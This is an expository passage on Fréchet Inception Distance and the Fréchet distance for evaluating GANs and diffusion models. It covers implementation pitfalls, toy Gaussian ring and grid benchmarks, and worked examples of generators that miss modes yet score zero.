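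No GAN was best overall. WGAN-GP had the best mean FID on CelebA, 30.0 against 55.0 for the non-saturating version of the original GAN. On MNIST it had the worst of the seven, 20.3 against 6.8 for the non-saturating GAN. With enough tuning, most of the GANs reached similar scores, and a "bad" GAN with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that reporting only the lowest FID is meaningless, because it depends on how many settings and random starts the researchers tried. They recommended reporting the distribution of scores for a given budget. They also warned that a program that only memorized and reproduced the training images would get an excellent FID.

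A follow-up paper, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), used FID to guide the search for settings. Over twelve rounds, an optimization program proposed ten settings at a time, choosing each new batch based on the FIDs from earlier rounds. The results favoured spectral normalization, a technique that limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. In one comparison, a GAN with a gradient penalty had to be tried with at least six settings to get its FID below 100, while spectral normalization reached a lower FID after two.

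### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

The lowest FIDs now mostly belong to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Researchers still rank them by FID, often in the same table as GANs. On CIFAR-10, *DiFA* (2026) lists a GAN called R3GAN at 1.96 with one network run per image, and a diffusion method at 2.00 with 25 runs. R3GAN comes from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025), which also supports its claims largely with FID, computed on 50,000 samples. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) reports record FIDs for diffusion models, including 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

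On ImageNet, papers usually compare 50,000 generated images with statistics from the whole training set, which is close to the original protocol. Many, including *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026), take the network and the reference statistics from the evaluation code of ADM, a diffusion model from 2021. Others use different code with the same sample counts. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses the torch-fidelity library to compare 1,281,167 training images with 50 generated images for each of the 1,000 classes. The paper also uses FID to choose the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a diffusion model follows the requested class, and reports each model's best FID over 16 values of the scale.

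Generating 50,000 images takes a lot of computing time, so some researchers use fewer while exploring. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), generating 10,000 images with one large model took about 12 hours on a high-end GPU. The paper uses 10,000 images for its broad comparisons. It repeats selected comparisons on another model with 50,000, and the ordering was the same. *RenGen* (2026) reports FIDs from groups of 12,500 images and warns that they are higher than standard FIDs and comparable only with each other.

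The best scores are now so low that they are hard to interpret. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or less. These generators match the mean and covariance of the training features more closely than the validation photographs do, but their images don't look more real than photographs. The paper concludes that FID has saturated as a measure of quality and proposes averaging FDs from several feature networks, each divided by the value for validation images.

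Some researchers now also train generators to reduce an FD directly. Salimans and colleagues had warned against doing this with the Inception Score. *AdvFD* (2026) addresses a problem it calls "Fréchet hacking", in which training lowers the FD on a fixed network's features but leaves errors that those features miss. It adds a second set of features that keeps changing as the generator improves. A milder version of the problem can arise even when no one trains the generator to reduce FID. The R3GAN paper points out that several leading GANs use a network trained on ImageNet inside their discriminators. ImageNet features can then leak into the generator and improve its FID, so the paper marks these GANs separately in its tables.

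### Choices that change the number

Two programs can give different FIDs for the same images. Parmar and colleagues traced much of the difference to resizing. To shrink an image cleanly, software must average neighbouring pixels over an area that grows the more the image shrinks. The common PyTorch and TensorFlow programs for FID averaged over a fixed area, which left jagged edges and noise. Parmar and colleagues shrank the same real photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels, once properly and once with the PyTorch routine, and the FID between the two sets was 4.36.

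They then tested StyleGAN2, a leading GAN at the time, on the same face dataset. Its FID was 2.98 when both real and generated images were resized properly, and 7.45 when the generated images were resized with the PyTorch or TensorFlow routine. This mismatch can easily happen when one group shares reference statistics and another computes its own features with different software. Using the flawed routine for both sets of images gave 2.75, slightly better than the correct procedure. The FID scores of recent methods on this dataset typically differed by less than 1.

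File formats also affect FID. Saving real face images as JPEG files at a common quality setting (75) produced an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though people could hardly see a difference. But lightly compressing the output of a StyleGAN2 model trained on JPEG photographs of churches improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48, because the model had not fully learned to imitate the JPEG artefacts in its training data. Parmar and colleagues also showed that the choice of resizing routine can change which model, or which checkpoint of a single model, gets the best FID. They released a library, clean-fid, with consistent resizing and ready-made reference statistics.

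Anyone computing FID must also choose which Inception weights to use. Salimans and colleagues used a particular file from December 2015, and Heusel and colleagues used the same network for FID. Other versions of Inception-v3 may classify images equally well but give different scores. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) notes that small changes to the weights can shift the Inception Score while barely affecting accuracy. Different versions remain in use. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) uses ADM's Inception features for ImageNet and an Inception network from another source for CIFAR-10.

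There is also no single reference set. In 2018, Kurach and colleagues found three competing ways of computing FID and warned that the results could differ by more than 10%. They preferred to compare with test images, while most current papers compare with training images. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) takes its CIFAR-10 reference statistics from one project's files for some comparisons and from another's for the rest, so that each rival model is scored as its creators scored it. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) uses one reference file to monitor training and another for its final results, and cautions that the Inception FD from monitoring is not the official FID.

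Lucic and colleagues measured an FID of 5.19 between real CIFAR-10 training and test images, with 10,000 on each side. R3GAN scored a much lower 1.96 on the same dataset, but with 50,000 generated images, so we can't tell from the two scores whether its images are closer to the data than real photographs are.

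## What happened when papers reported it on rings and grids of Gaussians?

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so it is hard to check what a low FD on images means. Researchers therefore often train GANs on points in the plane, drawn from a mixture of narrow Gaussians. They know where every mode is, so they can count the samples that land on each one and plot the rest. Most papers that use these datasets report the counts, and a few also report the FD computed directly on the coordinates. In one of those few, a generator that covered every mode and one that missed a fifth of the modes had FDs within 0.01 of each other.

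### The two datasets

The ring consists of eight Gaussians spaced evenly around a circle. In *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*, Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023) used a circle of radius 1, with centres at (cos(2πi/8), sin(2πi/8)) for i from 1 to 8 and a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate. They drew 50,000 points for training and 25,000 for testing. Neighbouring centres are 0.77 apart, or about 77 standard deviations, so the data look like eight dots on a plot.

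The grid has 25 Gaussians on a five-by-five lattice. In a common version, the centres are at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 on each axis and the standard deviation is 0.05. The Gaussians in a dataset usually have equal weight, so an accurate generator places an eighth of its samples in each mode of the ring, or a twenty-fifth in each mode of the grid.

### Modes covered and high-quality samples

Many later papers took their two counts, high-quality samples and covered modes, from *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017). A generated point is a high-quality sample if it lies within three standard deviations of the nearest mode's centre. A mode is covered if its centre is the nearest one to at least one high-quality sample.

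VEEGAN is a GAN with an extra network that maps data back to random noise. Srivastava and colleagues compared it with the original GAN and two variants. ALI also trains a network from data to noise, and Unrolled GAN lets the generator anticipate several future updates of the discriminator. They drew 2,500 samples from each trained generator and averaged over five runs:

| Model | Ring: modes (of 8) | Ring: high quality | Grid: modes (of 25) | Grid: high quality |
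|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 1 | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| ALI | 2.8 | 0.13% | 15.8 | 1.6% |
| Unrolled GAN | 7.6 | 35.6% | 23.6 | 16% |
| VEEGAN | 8 | 52.9% | 24.6 | 40% |

The original GAN has by far the best quality score on the ring, 99.3%, but it got that score by putting all its samples on one mode. A perfect generator would score slightly lower, because only 98.9% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies within three standard deviations of its centre. The FD would have shown this collapse. On a ring of radius 1, a generator that puts all its samples on one mode has an FD of about 2, half from the shift in the mean and half from the lost variance.

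Unrolled GAN has the opposite problem on the grid. It covers nearly all the modes, but only because it scatters points widely, and 84% of the points are not on any mode. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that either count alone can mislead and that researchers should report both.

The mode count is very lenient, because one sample is enough to cover a mode. On the ring, about three of ALI's 2,500 samples were good (0.13%), and they were enough for a count of 2.8 modes. On the grid with centres 2 apart, a generator that scattered 2,500 points uniformly over a 10-by-10 square would cover about 21 of the 25 modes on average, with a quality score under 2%.

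Together, the two counts still don't measure how evenly the samples are spread over the modes. A generator could send 90% of its samples to one mode, share the rest among the others, and still get the maximum score on both.

### The FD on the 25-mode grid

Doan, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) reported the FD next to both counts in *On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs*. Their method, acGAN, trains one generator against several discriminators of different sizes, and continually adjusts each discriminator's weight according to how much progress the generator is making against it. They argued that GANs miss modes partly because a strong discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient towards modes it isn't producing, while a weaker discriminator, which models the data more coarsely, still provides a gradient towards them.

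The first acGAN test used the ring, with a generator pretrained on two of the eight modes and then trained further on all eight. The generator recovered only two more modes with a single discriminator, but all eight with acGAN's three.

On the grid, they compared acGAN with the original GAN and with a "Uniform" version that gives its three discriminators equal weight. They computed the FD on the raw coordinates:

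| Model | FD | Modes covered (of 25) | High-quality samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 7.28 | 17 | 88% |
| Uniform | 6.64 | 20 | 93.4% |
| acGAN | 6.65 | 25 | 92.9% |

The last two generators differ by five in the number of modes they cover but by only 0.01 in FD, and the one that misses modes has the better FD. Such near-ties can occur because the FD compares only means and covariances, which can be nearly the same for sets with different numbers of modes. The FD ranks the original GAN last, as do the other two columns. Its ranking of all three models matches their quality scores but not their mode counts, though three models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

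The table is weaker evidence than it looks because Doan and colleagues trained each model only once, for 15 epochs, so we can't tell how much the numbers would change in a second run. The FDs also look too large. acGAN covers all 25 modes with 92.9% of its samples on target, so its FD ought to be near zero, but it is 6.65, and the paper does not explain why.

Neither missing modes nor sampling noise can be the main reason for acGAN's FD of 6.65. Suppose the centres are 2 apart. The total variance is then about 16, which is also the FD of a generator that always outputs the centre point, and 6.65 is over 40% of that. A generator that dropped a whole outer column of five modes but was otherwise perfect would have an FD of about 1.35. Two sets of 2,500 points from the same grid would typically have an FD of around 0.02. The 7.1% of acGAN's samples that are off target could produce 6.65 by inflating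 the variance, but only if they lay about 14 units out along each axis, and the grid ends at 4.

Two other explanations fit better. First, the samples may be spread very unevenly over the modes. If a generator sent 42% of its samples to one corner mode and shared the rest equally among all 25, it would cover every mode, get a near-perfect quality score and have an FD of about 6.6. The FD would then reflect a real fault that doesn't show up in the mode count or the quality score.

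The other explanation is a mismatch of scale. Researchers often divide coordinates by their standard deviation before training. If the generated points were on that rescaled grid while the real mean and covariance came from the original one, a perfect generator would have an FD of 2 × (2.83 − 1)² ≈ 6.69. This explanation is only a guess, but 6.69 is very close to the reported values. If the guess is right, most of each FD in the table comes from the mismatch and not from the generator's errors.

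The table contains one example of two generators with nearly equal FDs and different mode counts. We can't tell from it how often this happens, or whether the FD would rank these methods the same way if the experiment were repeated.

### Fréchet distances on other small datasets

In *Effect of Input Noise Dimension in GANs*, Padala, Das and Gujar (2020) used even simpler real data, single numbers drawn from a distribution with one or two Gaussian peaks. They kept the networks fixed, varied the number of random inputs to the generator, and plotted the FD against that number.

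For the standard GAN, the FD stayed low up to about 10 inputs, got worse after that, and rose sharply beyond 20. The FD tracked a failure visible in plots of the distributions, where the generated data were close to the real data with 10 inputs and far away with about 20. For WGAN-GP, the FDs were smaller and showed no particular trend.

The FDs were higher for two-peaked data than for one-peaked data, and Padala and colleagues took this as evidence of mode collapse. It could be, but two-peaked data are also more spread out, so the same relative error gives a larger FD. For illustration, two peaks at −5 and 5, each with variance 2, have a total variance of 27. A generator that gets the mean right and makes the standard deviation 10% too small has an FD of 0.27 on these data and 0.02 on a single peak of variance 2, with no collapse in either case. Complete collapse onto one of the two peaks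 would give an FD of about 39.

Carvalho and Ponti (2023), in *Dendrogram distance*, tested the FD without training a generator. They simulated generated sets by sampling from one true mode, then adding modes until all were included. Their ring had seven modes and a radius of 50, and their grid had nine modes and a side of 100. They called the score FID, although they computed it directly from the coordinates, without an Inception network.

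With evenly spaced modes, the FD reflected the number of modes well. Carvalho and Ponti then moved each mode by a random amount, up to a chosen fraction of the dataset's size, and repeated the experiment ten times at each noise level. The FD became unstable, and the same number of modes could get quite different scores. Their own measure, which compares how the points in each set merge into larger and larger clusters, changed more smoothly.

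This is better evidence than a single training run because the experimenters controlled which modes were missing. However, it comes from a paper proposing a rival measure. Moving the modes also changes the spread of the real data, so some of the variation in the FD probably comes from the datasets themselves. Still, the result suggests that the FD's good behaviour on the standard ring and grid depends partly on their symmetry, which there is no reason to expect in real data.

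An earlier paper, *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), avoided the problem of modes by using the FD to compare single Gaussians, which a mean and covariance describe completely. It plots the squared FD between the parameters of the true Gaussian and those of the generated one, for different learning rates and numbers of discriminator updates.

*Image Generation Via Minimizing Fréchet Distance in Discriminator Feature Space* (2020) trains a generator on eight Gaussians by minimizing the FD computed on the discriminator's last layer. The samples matched the data almost perfectly, and training converged faster than for the other GANs compared. The features in that layer are not Gaussian, and the paper leaves open why the method works anyway. The discriminator seems to matter more than the choice of distance, since every method that used one recovered the data, while two methods that minimized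 other transport distances directly on the coordinates showed signs of mode collapse.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Three recent papers train GANs on rings and grids of Gaussians. All three use FID for images, but none reports an FD for the points in the plane. This makes sense, because an experimenter who knows where the modes are can measure coverage directly.

Casas and Toutouh (2025), in *Multi-population GAN Training*, evolved populations of generators and discriminators. For two-dimensional mixtures, they reported a Wasserstein distance computed directly on the samples, the number of modes covered, and an entropy that is high when samples are spread evenly over the modes. VEEGAN's two counts don't measure this evenness. They used FID only for MNIST digits.

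*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) reported precision, recall and coverage. Roughly, precision is the share of generated points that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real points that lie close to generated ones. Coverage is similar to recall but stricter, and is meant to show how well the generated points fill the regions where real data lie. On a Gaussian mixture, an ordinary GAN had a precision of 0.992, a recall of 0.184 and a coverage of 0.083, the same pattern as the collapsed GAN in the VEEGAN paper's ring experiment. With pairing regularization and a gradient penalty, precision was 0.969, recall 0.957 and coverage 0.861.

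Lin and colleagues were mainly interested in collapse within a mode, where many different random inputs give almost the same output and each clump shrinks to a tight spot. The metrics for modes covered and high-quality samples can't detect this, since samples at the centre of a mode count towards both. The FD would hardly detect it either, because on the standard ring the width of the clumps contributes only 0.0002 to a total variance of about 1.

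*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) introduces a GAN loss and tests it on a grid of Gaussians with centres 1 apart. It counts a mode as covered if a sample lies within 0.15 of the centre. It also divides a 6-by-6 square into 80 × 80 cells and compares the fraction of real samples in each cell with the fraction of generated samples. The discrepancy runs from 0 for identical fractions to 1 for no overlap.

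Mode coverage and discrepancy ranked the methods in opposite orders. The new GAN and WGAN-GP covered all 25 modes in each of three runs, while a standard GAN covered only 8, 5 and 5. But the standard GAN had the lower discrepancy, 0.91 against 0.96. All three methods have very poor discrepancies, since two sets of 5,000 real samples differ by only about 0.14.

The paper describes the samples of the two GANs with better coverage as diffuse, which probably explains the result. If 5,000 points were scattered uniformly over the square, about ten would fall within 0.15 of each centre, enough to cover every mode, and the discrepancy would be about 0.95. Full mode coverage is therefore very weak evidence here that the generators learned the grid.

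### Different settings, different seeds

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same names for their datasets and measures. The grid in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* has half the spacing of the common version, which alone would divide any FD by about four. *IID-GAN* (2021) trains on 100,000 points for each dataset (12,500 per Gaussian for the ring and 4,000 for the grid), while Casas and Toutouh used 10,000 training points.

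The rule for counting a mode as covered varies even more. Srivastava and colleagues drew 2,500 samples on the grid and required only one sample per mode, where a perfect generator would send 100. *Dist-GAN* (2018) draws 2,000 samples and requires 20 per mode, a quarter of what a perfect generator would send. Welfert and colleagues required one where a perfect generator would send 3,125. A one-sample rule is easier to meet with more samples. If a generator sends one sample in 2,500 to some mode, it has a 63% chance of getting credit for that mode with 2,500 samples and is almost certain to get it with 25,000.

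The original GAN's results on grids of 25 Gaussians varied widely with the set-up. It covered 3.3 modes on average for Srivastava and colleagues and 17 for Doan and colleagues. According to a footnote in *VEEGAN*, the original GAN can recover all 25 with certain settings.

Some papers also reused baseline results from earlier papers. In *GDPP*, Elfeki, Couprie and colleagues (2019) copied all four rows of VEEGAN's table and added rows for WGAN-GP, with 24.2 grid modes and 28.7% high-quality samples, and their new method, with 24.8 modes and 68.5%. They justified the copying on the grounds that they used the same architecture and training procedure. But they also tuned the settings of the methods they ran, whereas Srivastava and colleagues had left VEEGAN at its defaults, so some of the improvement over the copied rows may come from tuning.

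The best evidence on random variation comes from Welfert and colleagues, who trained each GAN on the ring from 200 random starts. They changed the discriminator's loss so that the discriminator makes less confident predictions, which gives the generator smoother gradients. The original GAN covered all eight modes in 46% of the runs and none in 30%. With one setting of the new loss, those figures were 87% and 2%.

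With this much variation, a single run of each method is a poor test. If someone trained each of these two GANs once, there would be a 40% chance that both covered all eight modes and looked equally good, and a 6% chance that only the original GAN did, which would make the worse method look better. Doan and colleagues' comparison on the grid used one run per method.

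## How can a generator miss most modes and still score zero?

Training each GAN many times averages out luck, but it doesn't help when bad samples consistently get a good FD. On the standard ring, a generator that produces only four of the eight modes can have an FD of exactly zero. On the grid, a generator that produces only four of the 25 modes can also have an FD of zero. Readers can check both results by hand from the positions of the modes.

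### The mean and covariance of a mixture

Suppose a generator picks one of k modes at random, each with probability 1/k, and outputs a point near the centre of that mode. Write the point as c + e, where c is the centre and e is a small random error that averages to zero and has variance s² in every direction. The errors average out, so the mean m of the whole set is the average of the centres. A point's deviation from m is (c − m) + e. The two parts are unrelated, so their covariances add up:

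$$m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i, \qquad \Sigma = s^2 I + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (c_i - m)(c_i - m)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The first term of Σ is the spread within each mode and the second is the spread of the centres. On the ring, s² is 0.0001, so almost all the variance comes from the centres.

The ring's eight centres lie on a circle of radius 1, and their average is the origin. The squares of their first coordinates are 1, ½, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0 and ½, which average to ½, and the squares of their second coordinates also average to ½. The products of the two coordinates average to zero. The centres therefore have covariance ½I, where I is the identity matrix, and their standard deviation is √½ ≈ 0.707 in every direction.

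### Which modes are missing matters more than how many

Because the real covariance is the same in every direction, the FD on the ring has a simple form. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the generated set along its own two perpendicular axes. The FD is the squared length of m plus the squared differences between 0.707 and each of σ₁ and σ₂. If every generated point lies on the circle, the squared length of m plus both variances always equals 1, and the formula reduces to

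$$\mathrm{FD} = 2 - \sqrt{2}\,(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2).$$

The results for modes of negligible width are:

| Modes produced | Distance of the mean from the centre | σ₁ and σ₂ | FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| Two opposite | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.586 |
| Four neighbouring | 0.653 | 0.707 and 0.271 | 0.617 |
| Four alternate | 0 | 0.707 and 0.707 | 0 |
| Seven | 0.143 | 0.756 and 0.639 | 0.027 |
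| All eight | 0 | 0.707 and 0.707 | 0 |

The usual width of 0.01 changes the non-zero values slightly, so one mode scores 1.97 instead of 2. Four alternate modes still score exactly zero if the generator gets their width right, because the real and generated covariances then contain the same s².

On a ring of eight modes, a generator that covers two opposite modes scores slightly better than one that covers four neighbouring modes. A generator that covers every other mode, four in total, scores better than one that covers seven. Those four modes form a square with the same centre as the ring and the same spread in every direction, so the FD between the square and the full octagon is zero.

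The squared W2 distinguishes the real distribution from the generated one. Half of the real points lie in modes that the generator never produces, and each must move 0.765 to reach a neighbouring mode. Averaged over all real points, the squared movement is 0.293. Gelbrich's bound allows the FD to be zero here because it makes the FD only a lower limit on the squared W2.

The FD can even get worse as a generator improves. Suppose a generator gains one mode at a time. In the first column below, it adds modes in order around the circle. In the second, it first adds every other mode, which together form a square, and then adds the remaining modes, which form another square. Within each square, it adds one pair of opposite corners and then the other pair.

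| Modes covered | FD, going round the circle | FD, alternate modes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.459 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.617 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.327 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

When the generator adds modes in order around the circle, the FD behaves as one would hope. In the other order, the FD reaches zero at four modes, then rises to 0.047 when the generator adds a fifth, because the extra mode moves the mean off centre and stretches the set in one direction.

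Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight modes, only the two that form squares score exactly zero, and the average score is about 0.22. But the FD can rank generators misleadingly without an exact zero. A generator that lost only two neighbouring modes would score 0.130, which is worse than 26 of the 70 four-mode sets. If real GANs tend to lose neighbouring modes together, such rankings will be rarer than this count suggests, but the FD itself doesn't prevent them.

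A generator can also score zero with uneven weights. If it sends 90% of its samples to one square of alternate modes and 10% to the other, its mean and covariance are still exactly right. More generally, a generator that uses all eight modes has eight weights, which must add up to 1, put the mean at the centre and make the covariance round. These conditions amount to five equations, which leaves three degrees of freedom. The FD is zero for every set of weights that satisfies them.

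### Four modes out of 25

The grid has more modes, so a generator has more ways to miss some of them and still score zero. On each axis, the squares of the coordinates −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 average to 8. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the centres have covariance 8I.

Another generator could cover only the modes at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). Their mean is the origin. The squares of their first coordinates are 16, 16, 0 and 0, which also average to 8, as do the squares of their second coordinates. The covariance is 8I again, so the FD is zero even though 21 modes are missing. The squared W2 is about 6.4, or 40% of the total variance of the data.

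A generator that gives its modes equal weight needs at least four of them to score zero. Two points have no spread perpendicular to the line between them. Three points with the same spread in every direction must form an equilateral triangle, and no three points on a square lattice do.

Other subsets of the grid also score zero. The five modes at (−4, 2), (−2, −4), (0, 0), (2, 4) and (4, −2) include one from each row and column, and their coordinates are uncorrelated. They have mean zero and covariance 8I. The full grid has the same mean and covariance, so the remaining twenty modes do too. A generator can therefore score zero by covering these five modes, the other twenty or all 25.

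| Modes produced | Modes missing | FD |
|---|---|---|
| (±4, 0) and (0, ±4) | 21 | 0 |
| The five modes listed above | 20 | 0 |
| All except those five | 5 | 0 |
| All except the centre | 1 | 0.007 |
| All except one corner | 1 | 0.096 |
| The four corners | 21 | 2.75 |
| The middle row | 20 | 8 |

These figures again ignore the width of the modes. Losing a corner raises the FD about fourteen times as much as losing the centre, because a corner contributes far more to the variance and its loss also moves the mean.

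Whether anything like this contributed to Doan and colleagues' near-tie is unclear, because their paper doesn't identify the five missing modes.

### A single broad Gaussian

In the examples so far, every sample lands on a real mode. A generator can also score zero without reproducing any of the eight modes, by drawing points from one Gaussian centred on the origin with variance 0.5001 along each axis. This Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the ring data, so the FD is zero.

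The density of this Gaussian at distance 1 from the origin is about 0.117. A sample counts as high-quality if it falls within 0.03 of a centre, so the high-quality region is eight discs with a total area of 0.0226. Multiplying the density by the area gives 0.0026, so roughly 0.3% of the samples are high-quality, compared with 98.9% of the real data. On the grid, the matching Gaussian would have a variance of about 8 along each axis, and about 1.5% of its samples would be high-quality.

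Counting modes doesn't reliably detect the broad Gaussian either. With 2,500 samples, it would cover four or five of the ring's eight modes on average. With 25,000, it would almost certainly cover all eight. Its FD would also be zero, so only the quality score would show a problem.

The FD detects a broad clump only if the clump has the wrong width. *Position* (2025), a critique of measures of fidelity and diversity, includes a test in which one wide Gaussian stands in for two separate modes. In one dimension, the real modes sit at −μ/2 and μ/2, each with variance 1, and the synthetic Gaussian has variance 1 + μ². The real data have variance 1 + μ²/4 by the mixture formula, so the synthetic data are too spread out and the FD is above zero (about 5.8 at μ = 5). If the synthetic variance were 1 + μ²/4 instead, the FD would be zero however far apart the real modes were. A measure could therefore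 detect the difference in the published test and still be unable to distinguish one mode from two.

### Zeros exist for every dataset

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance has at least one other distribution at an FD of zero, so the zeros don't depend on the symmetry of the ring and grid. If the data aren't Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one such distribution. If the data are Gaussian, we can construct one by starting at the mean and moving one standard deviation along each principal axis, tossing a coin to choose each direction. The resulting distribution has the same mean and covariance as the data, but it can't be Gaussian because it consists of a finite number of points.

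Applied to the ring, the first case gives the broad Gaussian. The second case, applied to a Gaussian with variance ½ along both axes, gives the ring's four diagonal modes, at (±0.707, ±0.707).

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, give another recipe that works for any mean and covariance. It puts two points on each principal axis of the data, on opposite sides of the mean. Each point's distance from the mean is the square root of the total variance, and its probability is the variance along its axis divided by twice the total variance. In d dimensions this takes at most 2d points, whereas Chen's coin tosses can take 2^d.

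For the ring, the total variance is close to 1, and the recipe gives (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), each with probability 1/4. For the grid, the total variance is close to 16, and the points are (±4, 0) and (0, ±4). These are the same sets of four modes as above. To match the covariance exactly, including the width of the modes, the ring's points have to lie at a distance of 1.0001 from the origin, which is still well inside the modes. A generator that output only these four ring points, equally often, would have an FD of exactly zero and a quality score of 100%, even though it would miss half the modes and all the variety within the others.

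Earlier examples used more familiar distributions. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) compares a Gaussian with two-component mixtures, a uniform distribution and a Laplace distribution. The paper proposes fitting a mixture of Gaussians, rather than a single Gaussian, to each set of features. Chen cites it as one of the demonstrations that matching moments lead to an FD of zero.

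### Pulling a Gaussian apart

In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues measured how the FD responds as one distribution gradually turns into another with the same mean and covariance. Their reference was a round Gaussian in the plane, centred on the origin, with variance σ² along each axis. They compared it with an equally weighted mixture of four Gaussians centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ).

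When λ is zero, the four components lie on top of each other, so the mixture is identical to the reference. As λ increases, the components move apart, which alone would increase the overall variance. On each axis, two of the four centres lie at a distance λ from the origin and the other two at zero, so the centres contribute λ²/2 to the variance. Jayasumana and colleagues therefore reduced each component's variance to σ² − λ²/2, which keeps the total at σ².

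The FD was computed at seven stages, along with FD∞, which corrects the FD for finite-sample bias, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities between points.

| Stage | FD | FD∞ | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5875 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.794 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 17.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 78.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 202.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 244.9 |

The FD and FD∞ must be zero here because the construction keeps the mean and covariance fixed. The experiment shows that sample size doesn't cause the problem, since FD∞ has it too, and that a measure based on more than two moments can detect the change.

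The components can move apart only until λ reaches √2 σ, where their variance is zero and the mixture consists of four points. Jayasumana and colleagues noted that the true W2 is hard to calculate for such mixtures, but symmetry makes it easy here. The optimal transport moves each quarter of the Gaussian to its nearest point, and with σ² = ½ the average squared movement is 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.404. The FD misses this discrepancy, which is about 40% of the Gaussian's total variance of 1.

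This experiment also connects the two kinds of failure on the ring. With σ² fixed at 0.5001, as λ grows from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from the broad Gaussian that almost never hits a mode to four alternate modes of the ring, each with the correct width of 0.01. Every distribution along the way has the same mean and covariance as the ring data, so a training run that followed this path would have an FD of zero throughout, even as its samples went from nearly worthless to excellent but with half the modes missing.

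Jayasumana and colleagues blame the zeros on a wrong assumption that the data are Gaussian. People do justify the formula that way, but dropping the assumption wouldn't change the score, because the formula uses only means and covariances. *FLD+* (Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi, 2024) cites the same four-component example to support a different measure, based on the likelihood that a trained model assigns to the generated samples.

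Most papers that present these examples also promote a replacement for the FD. The possible bias hardly matters here, because readers can check by hand that the distances are zero. It matters more when judging how often to expect the problem, which can't be determined from a constructed example.

### Why the number of modes sometimes works

Carvalho and Ponti also simulated generators that cover only some of the modes, and found that the FD tracked the number of modes well on regularly spaced data. This is consistent with the zeros above because their ring had seven modes and their grid had nine, and on these datasets no incomplete set of equally weighted modes can score exactly zero.

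On the ring, a generator's FD can be zero only if the centres of its modes average to the centre of the circle. Treated as complex numbers, m points evenly spaced on a circle are the mth roots of unity. *Note on vanishing power sums of roots of unity* (2015) gives Lam and Leung's result that n such roots, with repeats allowed, can add up to zero only if n is a sum of prime factors of m. When m is 7, n must be a multiple of 7, so every incomplete set has a mean away from the centre. When m is 8, the only prime factor is 2, so n can be any even number.

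In the nine-mode grid, no smaller set of equally weighted modes has the same mean and covariance as the full grid. If the coordinates are measured in grid steps, they are −1, 0 and 1, and the variance along each axis is 2/3. For k modes with mean zero and the same variance, the squared coordinates along each axis must add up to 2k/3. That sum is a whole number, so k must be a multiple of 3. A set of three would need one mode in each row and each column, but the two coordinates are correlated in all six such arrangements. A set of six fails too, because the three missing modes would have to satisfy the same conditions.

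Both arguments require equal weights. On the same nine-mode grid, a generator that produces the four corners with probability 1/6 each and the centre with probability 1/3 misses four modes and has an FD of zero. On the seven-mode ring, a generator with suitable weights can drop two modes and still have an FD of zero.

Ruling out exact zeros doesn't guarantee that the score falls with every new mode. That also depends on the order in which modes are added, which Carvalho and Ponti don't state for their ring and grid. If they added modes in sequence around the ring, which had a radius of 50, the FD would fall steadily. For narrow modes, it would be about 5,000, 3,470, 2,120, 1,130, 450, 95 and finally 0. The FD would also fall steadily if they filled the grid row by row. A program would naturally use these orders, and they would produce the good behaviour that Carvalho and Ponti reported.

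The FD might not have tracked the number of modes if the generator had gained them in a different order. If the ring's modes are numbered 1 to 7 around the circle, a generator with modes 1, 3 and 6 has an FD of about 148, because those three are well spread out. Adding mode 2 raises the FD to about 410. The result on regular data is therefore consistent with the zeros on the eight-mode ring, but it shows only that the FD tracks the number of modes when the generator gains them in certain orders.

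### Displaced modes and the dendrogram distance

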